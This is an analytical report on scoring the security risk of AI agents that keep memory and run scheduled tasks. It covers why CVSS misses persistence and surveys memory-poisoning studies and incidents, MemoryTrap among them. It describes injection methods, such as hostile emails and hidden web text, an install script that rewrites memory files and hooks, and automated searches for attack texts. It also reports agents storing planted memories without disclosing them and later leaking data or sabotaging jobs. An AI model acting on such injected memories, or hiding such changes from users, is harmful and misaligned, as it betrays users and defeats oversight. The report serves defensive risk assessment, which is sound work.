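# Scoring the Risk of AI Agents That Write to Memory and Run Scheduled Tasks

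## What are standing capabilities, and what does a risk score measure?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began as chat programs. A user typed a question, a language model wrote an answer, and nothing carried over to the next conversation. Many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks in steps and using tools to, for example, search a mailbox, edit a file or fill in a web form. These agents often keep notes about a user between conversations and can run tasks at set times without a new request. Memory and scheduling are standing capabilities, meaning abilities that keep having effects after the conversation in which someone used them.

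Standing capabilities save users much repetition. They also mean that an attacker who gets one instruction into an assistant may have it take effect again days later, when nobody is watching. Organisations commonly use risk scores to decide which security problems to fix first. If a passing effect and a lasting one get the same score, organisations may fix some of those problems in the wrong order.

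### One hostile email, two outcomes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to the assistant. The model receives the user's request and the emails together, has no fully reliable way to tell commands from content, and follows the stranger's instruction.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for the company's agent product, illustrates indirect injection with a message that orders a transfer of $1,000. Anthropic names two conditions for such an attack to succeed. The agent must be able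 to read material from outside the user's trusted sources and take actions that could harm the user. If either condition is missing, the attack becomes harder.

How long the attacker's sentence can influence the model depends on where it ends up. A session is one conversation or run, after which the system discards the model's working text. In Claude Cowork, each session also gets its own temporary computing environment on Anthropic's servers, which disappears when the session ends. If the attacker's sentence reached only the working text, its influence ends with the session. Harm already done, such as a sent payment or a leaked file, may remain, but the attacker has to get a new message in front of the model to do anything more.

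In the other outcome, the assistant performs a memory write during the session, storing text that it will load in later sessions. The attacker's sentence, or a paraphrase of it, then reappears in those sessions as part of what the assistant has stored about the user. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Alternatively, the assistant sets up a scheduled task, a stored instruction that it runs at set times without a new request. The passing attack goes from the email to the working text to an action, while the lasting attack also goes through a store that feeds the working text of one session after another. Deleting the email doesn't remove what is in that store.

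### What current assistants store and schedule

Vendors' help pages from the second half of 2026 show how many of these capabilities are in ordinary consumer products, and when a person has to approve something. In their memory features, the products differ most in whether the assistant saves things without being asked.

Claude can save topics to memory during a conversation and use them in the next one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise. Users can read, edit and delete every entry. Claude doesn't save health, religion, politics or similar subjects unless the user opts in, and even then it doesn't save some items, such as government ID numbers. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the entries that came from it, so users have to delete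 those separately.

In August 2026, Anthropic connected the memory of its chat product with that of Cowork for tasks that run in the cloud (*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). This affects the email case because Cowork reads mailboxes and browses the web, and material that comes up there can now carry over into ordinary chats.

ChatGPT's memory is similar but has more layers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or, where the feature is available, that ChatGPT saves as useful context. A newer version continually updates a broader summary. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on sources such as past chats, files and content from connected apps like Gmail for personalisation. A saved memory also remains after the user deletes the chat that produced it, so to remove a piece of information,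 the user has to delete both, as well as any other source that contains it.

Google's basic feature is more conservative. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users add saved information by entering it in the settings or asking Gemini to remember it. This protects them only to the extent that the model can distinguish their requests from requests in someone else's email. Gemini can also draw on past chats without a saved note, and this setting was on by default when Google introduced it in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

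Gemini Spark, Google's agent, also keeps state in the remote browser and remote computer it uses for some of its work. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that cookies with sign-in details, and files from code it has run, stay there for future sessions. Google warns that an injected instruction might install compromised software "to achieve persistent data exfiltration". Its remedy is for the user to clear the stored data. A compromise can therefore last in places that the lists of memories and schedules don't cover.

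All three companies offer scheduled tasks. The table draws on OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* and, for confirmations, the Spark page above.

| | ChatGPT | Claude Cowork | Gemini Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A set time, or an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | A set time, or the user on demand | A set time, an email that matches a filter, or news on a chosen topic |
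| Highest frequency | Hourly on paid plans; up to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all tasks | Hourly | Hourly for timed schedules |
| How a task comes into being | A request in the chat; for event-triggered tasks, also a review of trigger, condition and prompt | A review of the proposed name, schedule and instructions, then a click on "Schedule"; or a form | A request in a task thread, or a form for timed schedules |
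| Approval during a run | Sending a message or changing outside data may need approval, and the task then pauses | Depends on the task's approval mode; a run may wait for a tool set to "Always ask", or finish without it | Gemini is meant to ask before it sends messages, changes data, buys things or submits web forms |

Claude's "Schedule" button is the clearest consent step of the three, because the user sees the instructions before they take effect. ChatGPT confirms an ordinary timed task only after creating it. OpenAI also notes that connecting a financial account may create a weekly finances task that the user never asked for. That task appears harmless, but it shows that a list of schedules can contain entries nobody deliberately made.

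A more basic limit of consent to a schedule is that the user approves the task's instructions before the material the task will read exists. One of Google's suggested schedules has Gemini look through the user's emails, calendar and files at 7 every morning. Anyone who knows the user's email address can send text that the next run will read. An attacker can therefore use a hostile email either to lead the assistant to create a new task or to reach a task the user set up in good faith.

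That leaves approval of individual actions, which depends heavily on Cowork's settings. In one mode the user approves actions manually, in another Claude screens them for safety before they run, and in a third nothing checks them. The automatic screening skips connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive. Automatic approval is the default in Cowork's browser side panel. Anthropic says that in either of the less supervised modes, Claude could act on an injected instruction before the user notices.

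Both Anthropic and Google warn about schedules in particular. Anthropic advises users against scheduling tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. Google tells Spark users that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. This advice is sensible, but the products let people ignore much of it, so two customers of the same vendor can run the same model with very different exposure.

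### Likelihood, severity and risk

Likelihood is the chance that something bad happens over some period, and severity is how bad the effects are if it does. Risk combines the two, in the simplest version by multiplying them. Suppose a firm has two flaws. The first has a one in a thousand chance of being exploited in a year and would cost the firm $1 million. The second has a one in ten chance and would cost $50,000. The first is twenty times as severe, but its expected yearly loss is $1,000, compared with $5,000 for the second. A firm that ranks the flaws by severity would therefore fix them in the opposite order from a firm that ranks them by risk.

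Standing capabilities can raise both likelihood and severity. A poisoned memory mainly raises severity, because one successful injection can do harm in many sessions. A scheduled task that reads incoming mail also raises likelihood, because every run gives an injection another chance to succeed. A method that measures only one of the two, even if it does so well, can miss part of the change in risk.

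Scoring methods also differ in what they score. Some score a single flaw in a specific piece of software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0 to 10 severity scale for software flaws, works this way. AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents from the software security non-profit OWASP, builds on CVSS by adding an amount for the agent's characteristics. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) rates the likelihood and impact of a threat to a product, defined as a particular attacker pursuing a particular goal by a particular route. Other frameworks classify a whole deployed agent, including its tools, permissions and supervision. For example, the Responsible AI Institute's TrustX ARC puts an agent in one of three risk tiers.

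In the email case, the flaw is that the model obeys instructions in content it reads. The threat might be that a stranger plants a false note by email to collect the user's calendar entries over the following month. The deployed agent is this user's assistant, with memory turned on, a mailbox connected and automatic approval selected.

Memory and scheduling fit awkwardly into the first of these descriptions because they are features that work as intended, not defects. The attack works by getting the wrong text into them. Someone scoring the flaw has to treat them as part of its consequences, while someone scoring the deployment can list them among its properties. Scores from the two kinds of method are therefore not interchangeable, even when both use words like "high".

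### What CVSS 4.0 counts

Other methods borrow numbers from CVSS. FIRST, a non-profit whose mission is to help computer security incident response teams, owns and maintains it. The current version, 4.0, came out on 1 November 2023, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

The core of the scoring system is the base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification document defines it as the severity that follows from a flaw's intrinsic characteristics, which stay constant over time. The score assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across deployments. An assessor picks a value for each of eleven metrics, and the combination determines the score. Five metrics describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what conditions it depends on, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to act.

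The other six describe impact, and each is rated High, Low or None, according to the security company Sophos. Three cover the vulnerable system, which is the one that contains the flaw. They measure loss of confidentiality (somebody reads what they should not), integrity (somebody alters what they should not) and availability (the system stops working properly). The other three measure the same losses in subsequent systems, which are other systems that the attack harms. If the assistant is the vulnerable system, a company file store that it can reach through a connector could be a subsequent one. The assessor has to decide which systems count as part of the vulnerable system and which are subsequent.

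The result falls into a severity band. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gives the ranges:

- None: 0.0
- Low: 0.1 to 3.9
- Medium: 4.0 to 6.9
- High: 7.0 to 8.9
- Critical: 9.0 to 10.0

Two further groups of metrics can adjust the base score. Threat metrics reflect how mature the available means of exploitation are. Environmental metrics let an organisation adapt the score to its own installation, for example to record a protective measure. A company that has switched off an assistant's memory would naturally record that here. A base score published by a vendor or researcher lacks this local information. In a guide written before the final release, the security company Rapid7 (2023) stressed that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. According to Rapid7, a score with both adjustments comes much closer to risk,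 but only the organisation that uses the software can supply them. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* also urges organisations to add both.

None of the metrics that determine the score measures how long a compromise lasts or how many times it repeats. The wording of the availability metric does mention duration, but a total loss counts as High whether it ends with the attack or persists afterwards.

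Version 4.0 has two optional metrics that are more relevant. Recovery describes a system's ability to resume performance and availability after an attack, and Rapid7 gives its values as Automatic, User and Irrecoverable. A poisoned note that stays in memory until somebody deletes it seems to fit "User", but only loosely, because the assistant may still perform well and remain available. Automatable records whether an attacker can automate exploitation across many targets, whereas a scheduled task repeats the effect on one victim with no further work by the attacker.

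FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* places both metrics in a supplemental group that does not affect the final score, and INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, an explainer from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the same. An assessor can record that recovery depends on the user, but a reader who ranks vulnerabilities by score alone won't see it.

The hostile email gets the same exploitability metrics against two copies of the same assistant, one with memory on and one with memory off. If the email can make either copy hand over the entire mailbox in a single session, confidentiality is already High for both, and a month of further leaks cannot raise it. The assessor may reasonably count the planted note as a loss of integrity, which raises the score of the copy with memory if integrity was not already High, but the increase is the same whether the note lasts a day or a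 year. The worst-case rule does not separate the two copies either. An assessor who takes a lasting compromise as the worst case for the product will give both the same base score. The copy with memory off keeps that score unless its owner fills in the environmental metrics.

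## How does a memory write keep one injection active, and how often does it work?

CVSS base scores ignore how long a compromise lasts. How much this matters depends on how a planted note survives from one session to the next and how often the whole attack works. Researchers have measured the separate steps of the attack, mostly on laboratory versions of real assistants, and the results vary widely with the model, the design of the memory and what the user asks for later.

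### From untrusted text to a later action

A memory attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the attacker's text, stores something derived from it, retrieves that entry in a later session and acts on it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two short formulas. M is the set of stored memories, and U is what the user supplies in a session, meaning a request and any attached document. W is the part of the system that writes memories. After the session, the store holds the old entries plus whatever W has added:

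M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session, the user supplies something new, U′. R selects entries from the store, and the language model G produces the answer y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker's document is part of U, which doesn't appear in the second formula, so all of its influence comes through M′. The attacker therefore doesn't need to be present in the later session, know when it happens or have access to the store. It is enough for the user to have once given the assistant a document that the attacker had tampered with.

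Assistants write memories in two main ways. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, the language model itself calls a memory tool in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Other systems use a memory manager, a separate program that reviews the conversation and selects what to keep. In the researchers' tests, the manager received the user's request and the assistant's reply but not the document, so it could store the attacker's claim only if the claim appeared in the reply. This adds an obstacle for the attacker, but a claim that does appear there reaches the manager in the assistant's own words.

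Systems also retrieve memories differently. Some, including ChatGPT according to the researchers, load every stored memory into every session. Others load only the few memories closest in meaning to the user's request, or have another model pick the relevant ones. Retrieving a poisoned entry doesn't guarantee that the attack works. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory writers often summarise or rewrite what they read, which may already have removed the harmful part.

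*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. Designers who make memory more cautious therefore give up some of that help. The paper's abstract traces the openings to nine structural weaknesses in the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the surrounding software, so a better model alone would probably not remove them all.

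### How stored text loses its origin

When an assistant first reads a document, it usually has some indication of where the text came from, which can help it judge the text but doesn't stop it from obeying the document. Pulipaka and colleagues uploaded the same eight files to three products and asked each assistant to describe what it received. Claude got the text inside labelled tags, and Gemini got it in a wrapper with the file name and type. ChatGPT got raw text with no visible wrapper, apart from page markers in PDFs.

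A memory write can hide where injected text came from. In one example from researchers, a marketing page leads the assistant to remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The stored entry describes the user and has the same form as entries based on the user's own words. Unless the system records each entry's source, the assistant can't tell them apart in a later session.

Loading the memory then puts the text in a more trusted position than before. The researchers rebuilt the products' system prompts, largely from publicly circulating copies. In these reconstructions, memories sit inside the system prompt or in a separate system message, close to the developer's own instructions. Text from a stranger's document therefore comes back among the instructions that the model is supposed to prioritise. The reconstructed Claude prompt includes a warning that memories may be malicious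 and an instruction to ignore suspicious ones. That presumably helps less with an entry about a favourite brand, which looks ordinary.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls mixing untrusted data with trusted data "trust laundering". He adds that companies often assume an AI memory is accurate because it is permanent. A rule may still be in memory because it is correct, because nobody has updated it, or because an attacker put it there.

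TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* retells a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a certain firm as the official provider for emergency bookings. The software that extracts the page's text passes on both hidden and visible text, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the firm. This last step can look harmless because the assistant's notes contain a wrong fact but no suspicious command. As one possible memory control, Forcepoint proposes storing a source and a risk score with each memory.

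*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of whether agents recognise hostile rules in their own memory. In 104 of its 496 security tasks for agents that work with real tools, the agent's memory already contains such a rule at the start. The user makes a harmless-looking request with a phrase that activates the rule, and the agent passes if it recognises the rule as unsafe and completes the legitimate part of the job. Across the full suite, agents running on twelve leading models often failed to recognise the attacks, and contaminated stored state was among the harder cases. Because the 104 memory tasks begin after the contamination, they don't measure how easily an attacker could have achieved it.

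### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco's MemoryTrap attack targeted a product that people were using, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Claude Code keeps notes about a developer's preferences and projects in memory files on the developer's computer. Cisco's researchers found that the version they examined loaded the first 200 lines of these files directly into the system prompt, and that the model followed them as if they were the user's own words.

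The attack began when the developer asked Claude Code to set up a project somebody else had written. Claude Code offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the developer approved. One of the packages included an installation script, which then ran on the developer's machine. Package managers allow such scripts for legitimate setup work, but attackers have long misused them.

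The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed Claude Code's global configuration for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. This hook ran before every prompt and added the attacker's text to the model's context. Finally, the script altered the developer's command-line settings so that Claude Code's automatic memory came back on at each launch, even if the developer had disabled it. The compromise persisted across projects, sessions and a restart of the computer.

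Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code complied on every prompt. The researchers then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key, the secret code a program uses to access an outside service. The poisoned agent recommended writing the key into a source file saved with the project's code. It advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning.

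Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, which changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer enter the system prompt. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team calls this the right fix for the path the team found. By April 2026, Help Net Security had described MemoryTrap as disclosed and fixed.

MemoryTrap is better evidence about persistence than about prompt injection, because the attack started with a program running on the developer's computer rather than with malicious text in the model's input. Someone who can run programs there has many other ways to do harm. Anthropic took a similar position, telling Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including scripts that run as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

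I think Anthropic's position is reasonable for the entry point, but it doesn't justify giving memory files the authority of a system prompt, and Anthropic did change that. Cisco describes no corresponding change to the hooks. Under Anthropic's definition of trust, the design allows a script to edit them.

### Sleeper memory poisoning: storing, retrieving and acting

The most detailed measurements come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who use the term sleeper memory poisoning because a planted entry can lie unused until a related request retrieves it. They tested six models that were current in spring 2026. For the storing stage, they made 700 test cases, each pairing a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases the goal was to plant a false preference, belief or personal detail. In the other 200 it was to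 make an agent do something harmful with its tools, such as leaking data or sabotaging a job.

One language model generated attack texts, another critiqued the ones that failed, and this repeated until a text worked across many documents. The researchers counted an entry as stored only if a third model judged that it kept the attacker's meaning.

They then tested 400 of the goals in new sessions without the original document. They tested preferences in conversations of three to six turns, and actions in simulated jobs for OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the planted entry. A separate model chose which memories to load.

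The table gives the results for related requests, with the figure for preferences first in each cell and the figure for actions second. The storing rates are for models that write their own memories, and the acting rates count only cases where the entry was in the model's context.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 94% / 98% | 42% / 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 92% / 96% | 54% / 79% |
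| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 91% / 94% | 69% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 90% / 95% | 83% / 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 91% / 95% | 78% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 95% / 95% | 85% / 80% |

The paper's introduction calls the 60% to 89% range a retrieval rate, but the results show that it is the acting rate for harmful actions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out because it rarely stored entries aimed at a harmful action, but once such an entry was in its context, it acted on the entry in 60% of related jobs. Its protection came mostly from not storing these entries, and that doesn't help when an entry gets into the store by another route, as in MemoryTrap.

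The storing rates also depend on how good the attack is. An older, simpler method that hides the attacker's goal in a fake user review planted a preference in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 less than 5% of the time and never in Sonnet. It worked 62% to 79% of the time on the other three models. The near-perfect rates for the GPT models therefore apply to an attacker who uses an automated search.

The rates also depend on the setup each model runs in. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted entries when the researchers ran it in a Claude-style or Gemini-style setup. They found no native memory tool in the public copies of Gemini's prompt, so they supplied a minimal one. The Gemini row therefore describes Google's model with a substitute memory tool.

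With a separate memory manager, the storing rate fell for every model. For actions on GPT-5.5, it dropped from 91.5% to 46.5%. When the researchers replayed the same conversations through five managers, the share of planted entries stored ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. An organisation can therefore choose a resistant assistant and still lose part of that advantage through the memory manager, which few of its users know about.

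The model that selected memories retrieved planted ones much less often when the request was unrelated to them. It retrieved planted preferences for 3% to 8% of unrelated requests and planted actions for 13% to 18%. This protection depends on the selection method. The researchers also tested a system that always loads the five memories closest in meaning to the request, from a store of 40 to 60. That system retrieved planted actions for at least 98% of unrelated requests, apparently because instructions for doing a job resemble most requests to do one.

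Instructions to leak data were harder to plant than instructions to sabotage, but every model attempted leaks in at least 44.4% of related and unrelated test jobs combined. When models didn't act on an entry, most ignored it without comment, while Sonnet explicitly refused more often. A silently ignored entry stays in the store, and the model may act on it when a later request fits it better.

The researchers also tested real web products with some of the attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results show that the attack can reach products, but they aren't success rates for the products, because the attacks were preselected, and they cover only the storing stage.

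### Why the end-to-end rate is lower

An attack has to get through every stage, so its overall success rate is the product of the stage rates, with each one measured only on the attempts that survived so far. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated this for one fixed attack. With GPT-5.5, harmful actions and related requests, the result is:

0.790 × 0.987 × 0.833 ≈ 0.650

Out of 100 attempts, 79 planted an entry in memory. The system retrieved 78 of these entries, and the agent acted on 65. Since no stage can add attempts, the overall success rate cannot exceed the lowest rate of any stage. The 79% storage rate is lower than the 91.5% in the table because reported rates can depend heavily on the attack and the set of tasks.

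The overall rate for the same kind of task was 63% for GPT-5.4, 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66% for Kimi K2.6 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For preferences, it ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%. The paper's abstract highlights that GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of preferences, but only 58% of attempts changed its answer to a related request. For unrelated requests, no model exceeded 1% for preferences or 5% for actions.

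A false memory may also fail if the agent can check it. *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course project by Arora and Menon, trained an attacker that became good at planting memories and getting the agent to retrieve them. But the agent could look up the true value with a tool, and it frequently saw the false memory and still gave the right answer. The result is plausible, though a student project deserves limited weight. It also suggests that facts with an authoritative source are harder to poison than preferences, because the memory is often the only record of a preference.

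These rates each describe a single later request, but a stored entry remains available for the requests after it. In the test with unrelated requests, 85 of 100 attempts planted a harmful action in GPT-5.5's memory, and the agent carried out 2 of those 85, or about 2.4%. If each unrelated request had the same independent chance of triggering the planted action, the probability of at least one harmful action over 30 requests would be 1 − (1 − 0.024)^30, or roughly one half.

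This is only an illustration, because it rests on two events and the requests are unlikely to be independent. A model that ignores an entry once may well keep ignoring it. Still, a low rate per request can mean a substantial risk over the life of the entry, which a one-session measurement leaves out.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark with several metrics for tracking the effects of poisoning for as long as it stays in an agent's memory. The poison enters once, through a single tool result, and the agent then continues with other work. One set has 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. Another has 31 sequences that mix four areas of work and run for up to 60 sessions, and some versions add a long history of harmless conversations first. Over a long sequence, the agent may also derive new notes from a poisoned one, and deleting the original doesn't remove them.

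### MINJA and the health-record study

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), in which an ordinary user corrupts an agent's memory by asking it questions, with no need for a document. The attack targets agents that keep records of past requests, including the reasoning they used, and retrieve them as examples when a similar request comes in. Through a series of questions, the attacker gets the agent to generate and store misleading reasoning. When another user later asks a similar question, the agent retrieves that record and follows the bad example.

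*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) notes that MINJA, unlike the earlier attack AgentPoison, doesn't assume that the attacker can insert entries into the memory directly. This makes MINJA relevant to any service whose users share one memory. It is less relevant to a personal assistant with a separate store for each user, because a stranger normally can't ask the assistant the questions the attack depends on.

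According to TechRadar, MINJA had an injection success rate above 95%, which measures how often the agent stored the malicious record, and an attack success rate above 70%, which measures how often the record later misled the agent. These rates are high for an attacker with no special privileges, but they come from favourable conditions.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) examines those conditions, using the example of an agent that writes database queries to help clinicians get patient data from electronic health records. The paper criticizes earlier work for mostly using agents with very little in memory at the start, few attack queries and a fixed number of retrieved records. A real hospital system accumulates many legitimate queries, retrieves different numbers of records depending on relevance, and serves many kinds of user.

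A poisoned record is less likely to be retrieved when the store holds more genuine records on the same topic. Suppose an agent loads the three past records most similar to a new request. If the store holds only ten records, a poisoned one on roughly the right topic has a good chance of being loaded. After a year of use, there may be hundreds of genuine records on that topic, many of them closer matches. MINJA's figures therefore show what can happen in a nearly empty store, and a scorer should not apply them to a mature system without a new test. The 40 to 60 entries in Pulipaka and colleagues' similarity test are more realistic for one person's notes, but still far fewer than a busy hospital would have.

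Other memory attacks have also relied on assumptions that favour the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises Zombie Agents, an attack delivered through malicious web pages, for requiring the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes simple duplicates would defeat the attack.

### What step-by-step evaluation misses

The delay between storing a memory and acting on it also makes testing harder. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories against agents with memory. A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes over a task or several interactions. The researchers tracked what happened to the agent over time as well as whether the attack succeeded. The colleague's account, in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*,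 lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

Some attacks looked like normal behaviour through much of the interaction. Slow-drift attacks make gradual changes, each too small to look wrong, and backdoor attacks do nothing until a particular condition occurs. Evaluations that judged each step separately could miss these two types in particular until the effects appeared in later interactions.

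The article compares the agent's memory to an employee's notebook where someone has secretly written that a certain person's requests already have approval. Nothing happens when the false note is added, and the employee may finish several unrelated tasks correctly. When that person later asks for something, the employee checks the notebook and agrees. An evaluator who looks at either step alone will see only an ordinary note or an employee following the records. To find the error, the evaluator has to connect the two steps and ask who wrote the note.

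Checks made when a record is stored have a similar weakness. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) found that these checks let through records that seem harmless but become harmful later, either when a trigger appears or when the system retrieves them together with other records. The attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* relies on joint retrieval, using tasks and stored experiences that each pass inspection individually.

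The Calgary trajectories were simulations, so their number can't be used to estimate how often such attacks occur in practice. They are still directly relevant to risk scores, because a security team that tests an assistant one session at a time will miss some lasting attacks. The team's score won't account for those attacks, however well the scoring method handles persistence.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

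Most of the public evidence comes from demonstrations. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reports that researchers are warning about the danger of memory poisoning. According to TechRadar, researchers have demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A formal risk assessment of Google's assistants also covers permanent memory attacks on Gemini.

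The clearest sign that memory attacks are used outside research comes from marketing. In 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers published a report on what they call AI recommendation poisoning, which means planting lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory for profit. Pulipaka and colleagues cite it, along with a 2025 Palo Alto Networks report on malicious web pages, as evidence that memory attacks are practical in realistic settings. A company that wants an assistant to favour its products has a motive to do this and may not see itself as an attacker. The harm to any one user is usually smaller than from a data leak, but biased advice about health or money could still cause serious harm.

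Few criminal cases are known, but that is only weak evidence that few have happened. The harm may come weeks after the injection, when the email or web page that carried it is gone. Many victims would have no reason to look for a false note in the agent's memory, and an investigator who finds one may be unable to trace it if the memory store doesn't record where its entries came from.

This gap limits how much the laboratory rates can contribute to a score. The 65% for GPT-5.5 is the chance that an attack succeeds once the user has given the assistant a well-made hostile document and later asks for something related. The likelihood of a successful attack over a year also depends on how many such documents reach the user, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of that number.

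## What does a recurring scheduled task add?

A planted memory has no effect until the user opens a session and, often, asks about something related. A scheduled task starts at its set time without the user doing anything, runs with whatever access the user gave it, and runs again the next day.

Scheduled tasks create two separate dangers. A task that the user set up may keep reading material from strangers, which gives an attacker another chance on every run. An injection may also create a task, or change an existing one, so that the attacker's instruction runs on a schedule. A user can make a legitimate task safer by limiting what it reads, but has to find and delete an injected one.

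### Legitimate tasks that read untrusted content

The autonomous assistant OpenClaw has a background run called a heartbeat, in which the software periodically starts the agent to check things like a mailbox or a news feed. The agent contacts the user only if something seems to need attention. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied the version of 24 January 2026. Heartbeat runs shared a session with the user's ordinary chat, but the chat window hid them by default. Text from a heartbeat could therefore influence the agent's next answer without the user having seen it.

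The researchers built a private copy of a social network for AI agents and posted false claims on it about software security, financial decisions and academic references. The posts contained no instructions for the agent, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would have found nothing. In the conditions that favoured the attacker most, the claims misled the agent within the same session in up to 61% of cases. The agent saved them to long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and they influenced its behaviour in a new session in up to 76%. Some false claims still carried over into later sessions when the researchers mixed them with harmless posts.

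A fix proposed in February 2026 removes uneventful heartbeat runs from the session's record. The researchers say the broader risk remains because background reading and conversation still share a context.

Some tasks are triggered by an event rather than a schedule. *BrokenClaw Part 1* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes an OpenClaw setup that automatically passes new Gmail messages to the agent, by default with warnings around the text. The user decides how often a scheduled task runs, but anyone who can email the user can trigger this kind of task, so an attacker controls the number of attempts, up to any limit the product sets.

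### What changes when nobody is present

During an ordinary session, a person may notice an odd reply, refuse to approve an action or ask the assistant what it just did. During a scheduled run at 3 a.m., the user is asleep and can't do any of these things. If the product requires approval, the run has to wait or finish without the action. This is safe, but it makes the schedule less useful and so gives users a reason to switch approval off. Without approval, the agent may have finished acting before the user wakes up.

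*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 test cases to compare mailbox checks the user had just requested with checks made in scheduled background runs. In each case, one hostile email, designed to plant a false memory, arrived among harmless ones. The attack counted as a full success only if the agent stored the memory, its visible reply didn't reveal the attack, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session.

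| Model and type of run | Stored | Not revealed | Changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, user request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, background | 94.6% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
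| MiniMax-M2.5, user request | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

With GPT-5.4, the email planted the memory almost equally often in both types of run, and the memory was equally likely to have an effect later. Full success rates differed because some replies gave the user a chance to notice. The effect was larger with MiniMax-M2.5 because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies, where a user who is present can read it. Sonnet 4.6 differed at an earlier stage, storing the false memory less often when a user had made the request.

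The researchers also added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack's full success rate fell to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the added sentence mostly exposed the attack without preventing it. With Sonnet 4.6, the full success rate fell to 23.2%.

A language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack, so these figures measure how often a user could have noticed it. Real users skim, and some would miss a sentence about an updated memory. Having a user present therefore probably helps less in practice than the table suggests, at least for models like GPT-5.4. The benefit also depends on the user knowing what to do after reading such a sentence.

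### The chance of at least one successful injection

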